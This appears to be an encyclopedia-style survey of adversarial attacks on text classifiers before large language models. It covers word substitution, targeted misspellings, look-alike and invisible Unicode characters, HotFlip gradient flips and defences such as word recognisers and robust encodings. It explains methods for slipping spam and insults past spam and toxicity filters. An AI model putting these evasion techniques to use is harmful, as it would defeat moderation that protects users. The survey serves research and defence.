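# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers before large language models

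## Text classifiers and what counts as fooling one

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. It might sort email into spam and legitimate mail, film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or news stories into sport and business. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although the right answer, as judged by a person, has not changed. Between about 2016 and 2022, researchers devised many procedures for producing such inputs, called adversarial attacks, and tested them on the neural networks that then performed best. Large language models have since overtaken those networks, whose scores are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the procedures and still disagree about what a successful attack proves.

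Some attackers want a practical result, such as getting a spam message into the inbox. In most of the research, attacks are one way to find out whether a model scores well on ordinary test data by picking up on superficial cues.

### From words to a label

Neural networks calculate with numbers, so the text must first be converted into them. The program splits the text into tokens (characters, words or pieces of words), looks up each token in a fixed vocabulary and replaces it with its embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings.

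The film-review classifier that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, built and then attacked is small enough to follow from end to end. Its vocabulary held 10,000 frequent words and one catch-all token for everything else. Each word became 128 numbers, so a review of 71 words became a table of 71 rows and 128 columns. The network worked through the rows in order, an averaging step condensed the results into a single list, and a last layer produced one raw score for "negative" and one for "positive". A function called softmax turns raw scores $z$ into probabilities:

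$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For instance, raw scores of 2 for positive and 0 for negative give 88% and 12%, so the program outputs "positive". After training on a little over 2,000 reviews, the model correctly classified all of them and 78.21% of about 500 unseen reviews.

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. An attacker does the same calculation for the input embeddings to find whether slightly raising or lowering each number in a token's embedding would increase the loss.

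Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the gradient at the word "good" were (0.5, −1.0). A replacement whose embedding differs from that of "good" by (0.4, −0.3) would raise the loss by an estimated 0.5 × 0.4 + (−1.0) × (−0.3) = 0.5. One that differs by (0.6, 0.5) would lower it by an estimated 0.2, which helps the model. An attacker can therefore use a single backward pass through the network to rank every word in the vocabulary as a replacement at every position, without trying any of them. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, point out that the estimate assumes the loss is close to linear around the original text and the rest of the text stays fixed. They doubt that either assumption usually holds, because swapping a whole word is a large jump and several swaps interact, but the attacks tend to succeed anyway.

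### Tasks, datasets and models

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. The usual datasets come from film reviews. SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) contains single sentences, with sentiment labels on both the sentences and the phrases within them. MR contains 10,662 short reviews, and IMDB contains longer reviews by users of the film website. AG News, which often appears alongside these datasets, contains news stories labelled by topic.

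Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The main dataset is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), one of the best-known attack papers, covered both classification and entailment.

In reading comprehension, the model answers a question about a paragraph. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a run of words in the paragraph. The model scores possible runs of words, whereas a sentiment model scores two labels.

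Three kinds of neural network come up repeatedly. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the text and responds to short patterns such as "not good". A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the tokens in order and carries a memory, parts of which it can keep or discard. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, is a transformer that computes each token's representation from all the other tokens at once. It is first trained on a large amount of unlabelled text and then on the task at hand.

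### Why the definition for images fails for text

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where researchers found in 2013 that a little well-chosen noise could make a network take a pig for an airliner. In the notation of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, a model $F$ classifies an input $x$ correctly as $y$, and the attacker looks for a perturbation $\varepsilon$ with

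$$F(x + \varepsilon) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \varepsilon \rVert < \delta$$

where $\delta$ caps the size of the change. For images the cap does nearly all the work. If nobody can see the difference, nobody can dispute that the picture still shows a pig.

A pixel can take any value from 0 to 255 and the result is still a picture, but a small shift in a word's embedding usually lands on a point that corresponds to no word. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) tried the standard image technique, the fast gradient sign method, on text. The method adds $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$ to the input, where $J$ is the loss, so every input number moves by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss. Applied to the characters of a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle, it changed the predicted class from "means of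 transportation" to "company", but it also filled the spaces between the words with stray letters and made the text unreadable. Altering only the characters with the largest gradients turned "dual purpose" into "dual purboce".

Even a well-formed edit is visible to anyone who compares the two versions. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Replacing "good" with "decent" changes one word, and so does replacing it with "awful", so a count of changed positions, a standard distance for images, treats the two edits as equal. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025), on evading hate-speech filters, still gives this as the reason image attacks do not carry over directly to text.

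Researchers use two kinds of similarity in place of invisibility. The documentation of TextAttack, an open-source library for running attacks, distinguishes them in *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*: the altered text may look like the original, with a few characters changed, or it may mean the same as the original, as a paraphrase does. Both are matters of degree and easy to misjudge. Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025), in *Adversarial natural language processing*, describe word-level attacks as edits that preserve the overall meaning, but their example changes "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible". That edit reverses the meaning, so a model that switches to "negative" is correct.

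### Oversensitive and overstable models

A model is oversensitive if a harmless edit changes its output. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) reproduces a film review that complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", which a model rated negative with 78.0% confidence. Someone replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The model then rated the review positive with 59.8% confidence, although readers would still see it as negative.

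Overstability is the opposite fault, in which the meaning changes but the output does not. Jia and Liang (2017) drew this distinction in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, where they compared "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". The sentences are about different people in different years, but a model that works by matching words treats them as interchangeable.

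The second fault alone does not produce an adversarial example in the sense used here, because the edit also changes the right answer. Jia and Liang avoided this by leaving the original paragraph intact and adding a sentence like the Tadakatsu one, so the correct answer did not change but the model could pick a wrong one from the added sentence.

### The parts of an attack and the attacker's access

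Roth and colleagues catalogue dozens of attacks using the scheme proposed in TextAttack. In this scheme, any attack consists of a goal, a set of permitted edits, a set of constraints and a search method. One example starts with the review "The movie was good", which a model correctly labels positive.

The goal might be to get any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). With only two labels, these are the same. The permitted edits might be to replace a word with a synonym from a thesaurus, such as "nice" or "decent" for "good". A constraint is an automatic test that the edited text must pass, such as that the new word is the same part of speech as the old one, or that no more than a tenth of the words change. The search method decides which edits to try and in what order, for example at random, from left to right, or starting with the word that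 most affects the prediction.

Many published attacks differ in just one of these parts. Differences in constraints matter when comparing results, because an attack with looser constraints has more candidates to choose from and will usually flip the classifier's label on more texts, even with a crude search.

How an attacker can search for adversarial examples depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The search is much easier if these include probabilities, because the attacker can see that an edit has cut the model's confidence from 95% to 70% and build on it. With only a label, the attacker cannot see progress until the label changes. An attacker who cannot query the model at all can still train a substitute, attack that, and hope that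 the examples transfer to the target.

### Measuring success

Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 texts in a test set. The attack runs only on those 900, because the model already gets the other 100 wrong. If the attack changes the model's prediction on 720 of them, the attack success rate is 720/900, or 80%. The model still classifies 180 of the 1,000 texts correctly, so its after-attack accuracy is 18%.

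After-attack accuracy equals original accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. A weaker model that classifies 600 of 1,000 examples correctly and loses 480 of them to the attack has the same success rate of 80%, and an after-attack accuracy of 12%. Readers therefore need both figures to work out how accurate the model was originally and how much of that accuracy the attack removed.

Neither figure depends on whether people agree that the original label is still correct. If readers decide that 180 of the 720 altered reviews have changed sentiment, only 540 adversarial examples remain, and the success rate drops to 60%.

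### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers were editing text to defeat classifiers well before anyone attacked a neural one. A typical filter of the early 2000s, naive Bayes, in effect weighted each word by how much more often it occurred in spam than in legitimate mail. It then added up the weights and blocked the message if the total passed a threshold. To lower the total, spammers padded their messages with words common in legitimate mail and used punctuation to break up words common in spam.

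Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this into a game in which each change to a message has a cost to the spammer. The best attack is the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the message's score below the threshold. If that cost exceeds the value of a delivered message, the spammer leaves the message alone. The paper notes that a spammer will not edit an email so heavily that it no longer helps sell the product, an early version of the requirement that an attack preserve meaning. It also assumes that the spammer knows every weight in the filter.

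Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they measured how well attackers could do with less knowledge, using filters trained on mail that Hotmail users had labelled. When an attacker with no feedback added random dictionary words, the message looked more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing this. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and adding 150 or fewer got half of the blocked spam past the filter. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words. This attacker constructed a message that the filter only just blocked, added one word at a time, and kept the words that made the filter classify the message as legitimate.

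Papernot and colleagues had white-box access to the film-review classifier described above, and the 2020 survey counts their attack on it as the first on a neural text model. For a given word, the program computed whether each of the 128 numbers in its embedding should go up or down, then substituted the dictionary word whose embedding differed from the current one in the directions that matched best. It repeated this on further words until the label flipped. The attack succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews of about 71 words. The researchers did not report the same figure for unseen reviews.

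The attack did not have to preserve meaning or grammar. It changed "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", which is ungrammatical but still a complaint. Wang and colleagues later entered both versions into a commercial sentiment service from ParallelDots, and its classification also changed from negative to positive.

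Liang and colleagues also required the altered text to remain useful to a reader and not attract attention. They used gradients to find the phrases that contributed most to each class, then inserted, misspelled or removed words by hand. Changing "film" to "flim" in an encyclopedia entry about a film changed the model's prediction from "film", with 99.6% confidence, to "company", with 99.0%. Their black-box version blanked out one word at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. It found about 80% of the same phrases.

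To check the results, 23 students each classified ten original and ten altered texts. They correctly classified 94.2% of the originals and 94.8% of the altered texts, and found only 12 of 594 changes. This is good evidence that the changes didn't affect the correct labels, but people had spent about 15 minutes crafting each example. Some examples contained invented facts, such as a light aircraft's appearance in a romantic film.

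Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, automated the editing. Their program ranked the words of a review by their contribution to the prediction and worked through them in that order, deleting adverbs, inserting adverbs before adjectives, or replacing words with synonyms, typos that are real words, or terms whose connotations depend on the film's genre. The edits lowered a CNN's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 74.53% to 32.55%, or to 57.31% without the genre terms.

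The lower accuracy figure, 32.55%, may greatly overstate how often the model withstood the attack. In the published pseudocode, the attack starts from whatever the model predicts and stops when the prediction changes, so it would also run on reviews the model had already misclassified. With two classes, flipping a wrong prediction makes it correct. The program flipped the predictions for 90.64% of the test reviews. If it flipped right and wrong predictions at the same rate, accuracy would end up near 30%, and most of the correct predictions would be errors that the attack had accidentally corrected.

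The edits also may not always preserve a review's meaning. An automatic similarity score between original and altered reviews averaged 0.92 out of 1, but in one published example, the edit changed a reviewer's praise for a vampire film from "a real winner" to "a real whiner".

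## Misspellings and character noise

In Samanta and Mehta's review, a misspelling of "winner" happened to produce another word, "whiner." Most misspellings are not words, but readers can easily tell that "beuatiful" means "beautiful." An attacker can therefore misspell a word to disrupt the model while keeping it readable to people, without a thesaurus or any knowledge of grammar.

| Edit | "excellent" becomes |
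|---|---|
| Swap two adjacent letters | excelelnt |
| Drop a letter | excllent |
| Insert a letter | excelplent |
| Hit a neighbouring key | excellemt |
| Substitute a look-alike symbol | exce1lent |
| Insert an invisible Unicode character | excellent |

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every character in every script. Some of those characters are invisible, so the last row looks unaltered.

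### How a changed letter reaches the model

How much a misspelling harms a classifier depends on what the model uses as tokens. A word-level model gives every word outside its vocabulary the same "unknown" embedding. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, count about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. A random misspelling of "excellent" will therefore almost always fall outside the dictionary, and the model loses whatever the word contributed to the prediction.

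BERT splits an unfamiliar string into shorter pieces that are in its vocabulary. It might split "excelelnt" into "excel", "el" and "nt", whose embeddings it learned from other words. According to Sperduti and Moreo's survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), Benamar and colleagues tested how much a misspelling changes a word's representation. They took 100 misspelled words from each of three kinds of French text and compared the representations that two French versions of BERT gave the misspelled and correct forms. The average similarity was 0.39 for medical text, 0.27 for emails and 0.19 for legal text, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

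A character-level model has no unknown words, but misspellings can still disrupt it because its filters respond to short runs of letters. Swapping letters breaks up those runs. Dropping or inserting a letter does too, and it also changes the distance between the letters on either side. A look-alike symbol is encoded as a different number from the letter it imitates, so nothing in the input shows that the two are related. An invisible character takes up a position like any other character.

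### Random typos in translation

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) drew wide attention to the problem with a study of translation that involved no attacker. Belinkov and Bisk took transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, added errors without using the models to choose them, and had neural systems translate the result into English. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

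Their synthetic errors included swapping two inner letters in every word of four or more letters, replacing one letter in every word with a neighbour on the keyboard, and scrambling whole words. For natural errors they collected misspellings that people had really made, from Wikipedia's edit histories and from the writing of language learners. Wherever the talks contained a word with a recorded misspelling, they put the misspelling in. These are their BLEU scores for German:

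| System | Clean text | Swaps | Neighbouring keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN (characters within words) | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char (characters only) | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus (word pieces) | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

A German speaker who did not know the text easily translated a passage of scrambled words, while the translation model char2char produced repetitive text about the features of "the Cambridge Universtten". This comparison involved only one person and one passage, but it is consistent with earlier psychological work on reading jumbled words.

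The natural errors in the table affected only about 40% of the German test words, while the keyboard errors affected every word, so the milder effect of natural errors does not show that a human misspelling does less harm than a random one. Both rates are far higher than in most writing. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) tested a different translation model at several rates of natural errors. Its German score fell from 34.20 on clean text to 32.73 when 2.4% of words had errors, 27.93 at 9.7% and 12.49 at 39.4%.

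Belinkov and Bisk also tried running the misspelled texts through Google's spell checker, accepting its first suggestion each time, before giving them to Google Translate. The German score rose from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below the 38.7 for clean text. In Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of possible word endings, the score fell from 12.3 to 11.2.

### Choosing which words to misspell

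Attackers can target their misspellings instead of choosing them at random. HotFlip requires the model's parameters and uses gradients to estimate which edit would be most damaging. Gao and colleagues' DeepWordBug needs only the model's output scores. It ranks the words by importance, then misspells them in that order.

They propose several ways to score a word $x_i$ in a text of $n$ words, where $F$ is the model's score for its prediction. The replace-1 score puts the unknown token in the word's place and records how far $F$ drops, much as Liang and colleagues had blanked out words. The other two basic scores run the model on fragments of the text:

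$$\text{head}(x_i) = F(x_1, \dots, x_i) - F(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

$$\text{tail}(x_i) = F(x_i, \dots, x_n) - F(x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

The head score measures what the word adds to everything before it, and the tail score measures what it adds to everything after it. The combined score is the head score plus a weighted tail score.

This example uses one of their sentences, "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", with invented numbers. The model rates the sentence positive with probability 0.95, which falls to 0.65 when the unknown token replaces "favorite", so the replace-1 score of "favorite" is 0.30. "This is definitely my favorite" gets 0.92 and "This is definitely my" gets 0.60, so the head score is 0.32. "favorite restaurant" gets 0.90 and "restaurant" alone gets 0.52, so the tail score is 0.38. With equal weights, the combined head and tail score is 0.70. The same calculation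 gives "definitely" 0.15 and the other words less.

The program now misspells "favorite" as "favorxte". A word-level model maps this to the unknown token, so the input is the same as in the replace-1 test and the probability drops to 0.65, but the label is still "positive". The program then misspells "definitely", and the probability for "This is definjtely my favorxte restaurant" might drop to 0.45, which flips the label. For a word-level model, it hardly matters which letter changes, since nearly every misspelling maps to the same unknown token. The published algorithm does not check for a flip. It continues down the list until it reaches a limit, which Gao and colleagues set as an edit distance, the number of single-letter changes.

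With an allowance of 30, misspelling the words ranked highest by the combined score cut an LSTM's accuracy on AG News from 90.5% to 24.8%. Misspelling randomly chosen words under the same limit left accuracy at 89.3%, so the drop came almost entirely from the ranking. The abstract reports that accuracy fell by an average of 68% for the LSTM and 48% for a character-level CNN. These are decreases relative to the original accuracy, averaged over eight datasets, not percentage points.

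Thirty edits is also a lot for a short text. AG News items averaged about 41 words, so the attack could misspell nearly three-quarters of the words in an item. Messages in the spam dataset averaged 190 words, so the same number of edits could misspell only 16% of them. Vijayaraghavan et al. (2019) object in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* that so many misspellings may irreversibly change a text's meaning. Accuracy with only a few edits allowed is more informative for anyone who wants the original label to stay correct.

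Altered texts made to fool one LSTM also worked against others, cutting their accuracy from around 90% to between 20% and 50%, even when those models used different embeddings. This makes sense because a word missing from one English vocabulary is usually missing from another, and the words that reveal a topic or an opinion are much the same for every model.

*TextBugger* (2018) applied this kind of attack to commercial services, with white-box and black-box versions. As Sperduti and Moreo describe it, the program first finds the sentences that the classifier labels with the highest confidence, then misspells the words in them whose removal would change the output. Starting with sentences narrows the search in a long document. The attack deceived text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, and some examples made against offline models also worked on online services. A user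 study found that the changes had little effect on readers' understanding. Several later benchmarks for language models use TextBugger to generate their misspellings.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

Someone posting an insult may misspell it so that it gets past a toxicity filter but readers still understand it. Hosseini and colleagues showed in 2017 that slightly misspelling offensive words could greatly lower the toxicity score from Perspective, Google's service for rating comments. Social media users have found similar tricks on their own, such as replacing letters with digits and symbols that resemble them.

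Eger and colleagues (2019) studied such look-alikes systematically by replacing letters with visually similar characters from across Unicode, such as accented letters. They found that language-processing models did much worse on the altered text, although people could still read it. Word lists and spelling rules are poor protection against this because the characters are similar in shape, and an ordinary model receives no information about shape. Some researchers have since built models that process text as an image. Sperduti and Moreo report that one of these, PIXEL, held up well on text containing visually similar characters.

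Boucher and colleagues used invisible characters, as well as control characters that change the order in which text appears. The altered text can look identical to the original and still change a model's output. These attacks are the closest text equivalent of the invisible changes used against image models. Developers can remove many invisible characters before the text reaches the model, but this does not protect against ordinary typos.

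### One letter against BERT

Attacks that make up to 30 edits can be criticised for garbling the text. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, limited theirs to one or two. Each edit could swap, drop or insert a letter, or replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key. The attack skipped common function words and words of fewer than four letters, and it never changed a word's first or last letter. The program tried every permitted edit to a review until one changed the prediction. For a two-letter attack, it kept the single edit that had lowered the model's confidence most and searched again over the remaining words.

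| Sentiment model, by type of token | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| LSTM, characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| LSTM, words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| BERT, word pieces | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

A single wrong letter somewhere in the text was enough to flip BERT's label for about half the film reviews it had classified correctly. A small check with human readers suggests that the original labels still applied. The sentiment was intact in 48 of 50 attacked reviews that had fooled the model, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

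BERT and the character-level model lost a larger share of their accuracy than the word-level model did, although they can use the undamaged parts of a word. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of choices each model gives an attacker. The word-level model turns almost every misspelling of "beautiful" into the same unknown token, so if that token does not flip the label, the attacker has little else to try on that word. For the other models, each misspelling is a new input, and one of them may flip the label. Inserting letters or replacing them with neighbouring keys, which introduces new letters and so produces more variants, did more damage than swapping or dropping letters.

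Retraining barely helped. After extra training on randomly misspelled reviews, BERT scored 41.0% under the one-letter attack, lower than it scored without that training. Repeated training on misspellings that had fooled the model brought its score to 47.0%. The models learned the attacked words in the training set but did not generalize to new ones.

### Recognising the intended word

To defend the classifier, Pruthi and colleagues put a second model in front of it, a word recogniser that corrects misspellings. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. An LSTM then uses the whole sentence to predict each intended word from a vocabulary of 10,000. The researchers trained the recogniser on film reviews with a random error in each word. It needs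 no sentiment labels, and one copy can serve several classifiers.

When the recogniser cannot identify a word, it can pass the string on unchanged, hand it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replace it with "a", which carries no sentiment. The word error rate below is the share of words the recogniser gets wrong when every eligible word has an error.

| Treatment of unknown words | Word error rate | Sensitivity | BERT after one edit |
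|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Use a second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

The most accurate recogniser was not the best defence. Replacing unknown words with "a" throws information away and makes more mistakes, yet it restored BERT to 75.0%, at a cost of two points on clean text. Pruthi and colleagues trace the difference to sensitivity, which measures how many different inputs an attacker can still get through to the classifier:

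$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{average over sentences of } \frac{\text{distinct inputs reaching the classifier}}{\text{misspelled versions tried}}$$

If a sentence has 100 misspelled versions and the recogniser reduces them to 11 different outputs, its sensitivity is 11%. Each distinct output gives the attacker another chance to fool the classifier. A recogniser that corrects 93 words in 100 but turns the rest into many different wrong words can give the attacker more chances than one that replaces the words it fails to recognise with "a".

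For the word-level LSTM, adding the second recogniser cut the word error rate from 10.2% to 6.9% but raised sensitivity from 11.3% to 13.1%, and accuracy under attack fell from 63.2% to 59.6%. The error rate still matters, because a recogniser that turned every word into "a" would have almost no sensitivity but would be useless.

After The Deadline, an open-source spell checker, brought BERT's accuracy to 67.0% when the attacker could use all four edits. The spell checker did slightly better than the recogniser against neighbouring-key typos alone, the kind of error spell checkers are designed to fix, and worse against the other three edits.

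### Training on noise

Training on random typos gave little protection against Pruthi and colleagues' attacker, but many systems only have to cope with careless typing. For those systems, results depend heavily on which typos the training data includes. Belinkov and Bisk found that a model learned to handle the kind of noise it was trained on and little else. Their German charCNN, trained on fully scrambled words, scored 33.56 on scrambled text, 3.00 on keyboard errors and 14.47 on natural errors. Training on natural errors raised the natural score to 34.59 but lowered the clean score from 34.79 to 25.79. Some of the same natural misspellings appeared in both the training and test data. Training on a mixture of all three kinds of noise gave scores of about 30 or more on every test set.

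The researchers examined about 40 of the natural German errors and found that 34% came from how words sound and 32% were missing letters. Their synthetic noise did not include either type of error.

Karpukhin and colleagues added deletions and insertions. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance of each of four edits (deletion, insertion, substitution and swap), with new errors drawn on each pass through the data. On German text with as many natural errors as possible, this raised the BLEU score from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering about half of the loss caused by the errors, while the score on clean text fell slightly, from 34.20 to 33.53. Leaving deletions out of the mixture reduced the score on the noisy text to 14.96, while leaving out swaps reduced it only to 23.07.

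The benefit was small at error rates closer to those of ordinary writing. Noise training gained 0.22 points when 2.4% of German words were misspelled. It made no clear difference on Reddit posts, probably because they differ more in slang, new names and emoticons than in typing errors.

### Giving many typos one code

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) let the attacker make one typo in every word, still leaving the first and last letters in place. Under these rules, even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions. A search that examined a tiny fraction of the possibilities reduced BERT's average accuracy on six language-understanding tasks from 86.2% to 6.6%. Placing Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser in front of BERT raised the average under attack to 35.3%. On the sentiment task alone, accuracy with the recogniser was 53.2%, well below the 75.0% in the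 one-letter test.

Their alternative assigns words to groups, gives each group a single code, and trains the classifier on the codes instead of trying to guess the intended word. Suppose an attacker writes "aut", which could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt". If both words share a code, the ambiguity does no harm. The simplest version groups any two words that share a possible typo, so "at" and "about" can end up together merely because a chain of other words links them.

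Large groups make it harder to tell words apart, so Jones and colleagues balance two aims. Stability means that the typos of a word lead to few different codes:

$$\text{Stab}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\, |B(w_i)|$$

Here $C$ is the grouping, $\rho(w_i)$ is how often word $w_i$ occurs, and $|B(w_i)|$ is the number of codes its typos can receive. The other aim, fidelity, is for common words to keep their own codes. The program starts with each word in its own group and repeatedly merges the pair that most improves a weighted sum of the two aims, until no merge helps. A typo that could belong to several groups gets the code of the most frequent word it might stand for.

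For 66% of the sentiment reviews, every permitted combination of typos produced the same sequence of codes. Most other texts produced only a few sequences, so a computer can run the classifier on all of them and determine whether any permitted misspelling succeeds. Average accuracy against the worst permitted misspellings was 71.3%. This figure is exact, but the recogniser's 35.3% is an upper bound, because a better search might find more successful attacks. The guarantee does not cover other edits, such as changing a word's first letter or substituting a look-alike symbol.

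The codes also lowered accuracy on clean text, from 86.2% to 76.1% on average. On RTE, a small entailment dataset with two labels, it fell from 71.1% to 59.2%, and worst-case accuracy was 49.8%, no better than random guessing. A service that is rarely attacked would, on average, misclassify about ten more inputs in every hundred in exchange for protection it seldom needs.

### Later models

The effect of a typo also depends on the task. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2007 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which errors in up to 40% of the words harmed topic classifiers less than expected. A sports report contains dozens of words that indicate its topic, but the sentiment of a one-sentence review may depend on a single word. Misspellings still affected more powerful models. In tests by Moradi and Samwald (2021), synthetic misspellings reduced the accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by 33%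 in text classification and 30% in sentiment analysis.

Ravichander and colleagues (2021) collected natural errors directly, rather than inserting them from a list, by having people retype questions while unable to correct their mistakes. Every question-answering model they tested did worse on the retyped questions, though synthetic errors were slightly more harmful on average.

The survey's evidence on large language models comes mostly from benchmarks that mix misspellings with changes to words and syntax. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost a notable amount of accuracy on AdvGLUE++, a collection of adversarially altered test questions, but on the earlier AdvGLUE they held up better than smaller models such as DeBERTa. The number of misspellings in each collection is not specified, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss they caused. Two other benchmarks, PromptRobust and eBench, put misspellings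 in the instructions to the model and measured their effect separately. Performance dropped significantly across the models tested, though much less for GPT-4 than for the rest.

The language models in these comparisons all date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to the models of 2026. Sperduti and Moreo also found fewer papers on misspellings since large language models became dominant, and hardly any new defences, which they attribute to the cost of experiments on such large models.

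## Using gradients to choose the most damaging edit

DeepWordBug finds the word that matters most to a classifier, but not the most damaging misspelling of it. Pruthi and colleagues' attack finds that misspelling by running the model on every permitted edit. An attacker who has the model's parameters can instead compare all the edits at once using gradients. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this for character-level models, and most later gradient attacks on text build on its method.

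### A flip as a direction

The model receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one slot for every symbol in the alphabet. The character's own slot contains 1 and the rest contain 0. Replacing the "d" of "mood" with "P" means subtracting 1 from the "d" slot and adding 1 to the "P" slot. Ebrahimi and colleagues call such a replacement a flip.

A backward pass gives the derivative of the loss for every slot, including those that contain 0. For a flip from $a$ to $b$, the $b$ slot goes up by 1 and the $a$ slot goes down by 1, so the estimated gain in loss is

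$$\text{gain}(a \to b) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

where $J$ is the loss and $x$ is the one-hot vector at that position. Suppose the derivative is 0.2 for the present letter "d", 1.1 for "P" and 0.7 for "t". Flipping to "P" has an estimated gain of 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and flipping to "t" has 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the attack prefers "mooP" to "moot". One forward and one backward pass supply these numbers for every symbol at every position in the text.

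This is the same estimate as for replacing "good" in the two-number example above. A one-hot vector picks out one row of the embedding table, so the derivative for a slot is the gradient at the embedding multiplied by the row for that slot's symbol.

### When the estimate is wrong

The estimate assumes that the loss rises at the same rate from "d" to "P". If the loss instead rises steeply at first and then levels off, "P" might add only 0.3 while "t", which had the lower estimate, adds 0.6. The attack would then choose "P" even though "t" does more damage.

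Gradient estimates become less reliable when the tokens are words or pieces of words, because there are tens of thousands of candidates and many are far from the original token. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the estimated ranking of replacements with the true one on search models that match passages to queries by their embeddings. The gradient ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time, so it is much better for producing a shortlist than for making the final choice.

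A gradient-based score can be less accurate at estimating how much a word swap will change the loss than at ranking the possible swaps. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, used a similar score to find word swaps that would lower an LSTM's loss on film reviews. In one test the score predicted a fall of 0.0012, but the loss fell from 0.4457 to 0.0782. Their score leaves out the derivative for the word already in the text, which may explain part of the gap. The predicted direction was right in their experiments.

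Attackers have two ways to reduce these errors. One is to consider only replacements close to the current token, where the estimate is most accurate. *GlitchMiner* (2024) does this when searching for tokens that make language models malfunction. The other is to shortlist candidates with the gradient and then run the model on them. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) did this in a variant of HotFlip called HotFlip+. On toxic comments, HotFlip+ needed 3.2 flips on average to change the prediction, compared with 4.5 for a standard HotFlip search, but took almost three times as long.

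Misleading gradients can also make a fragile model look more robust than it is. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment model altered so that its gradients pointed to the first word of the text. HotFlip typically wasted its first flip on that word. A single flip fooled the original model on 31.7% of the texts, but HotFlip needed two flips to fool the altered model on about the same share. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless an attack that does not use gradients also fails.

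### Insertions, deletions and several edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion as a series of flips. The model stores each word in a fixed number of positions, with blanks at the end. Inserting "h" into "cat" to make "chat" changes the second position from "a" to "h", the third from "t" to "a" and the fourth from blank to "t". The estimated gain is the sum of the gains from these three flips. A deletion works the same way, with the later letters moving left.

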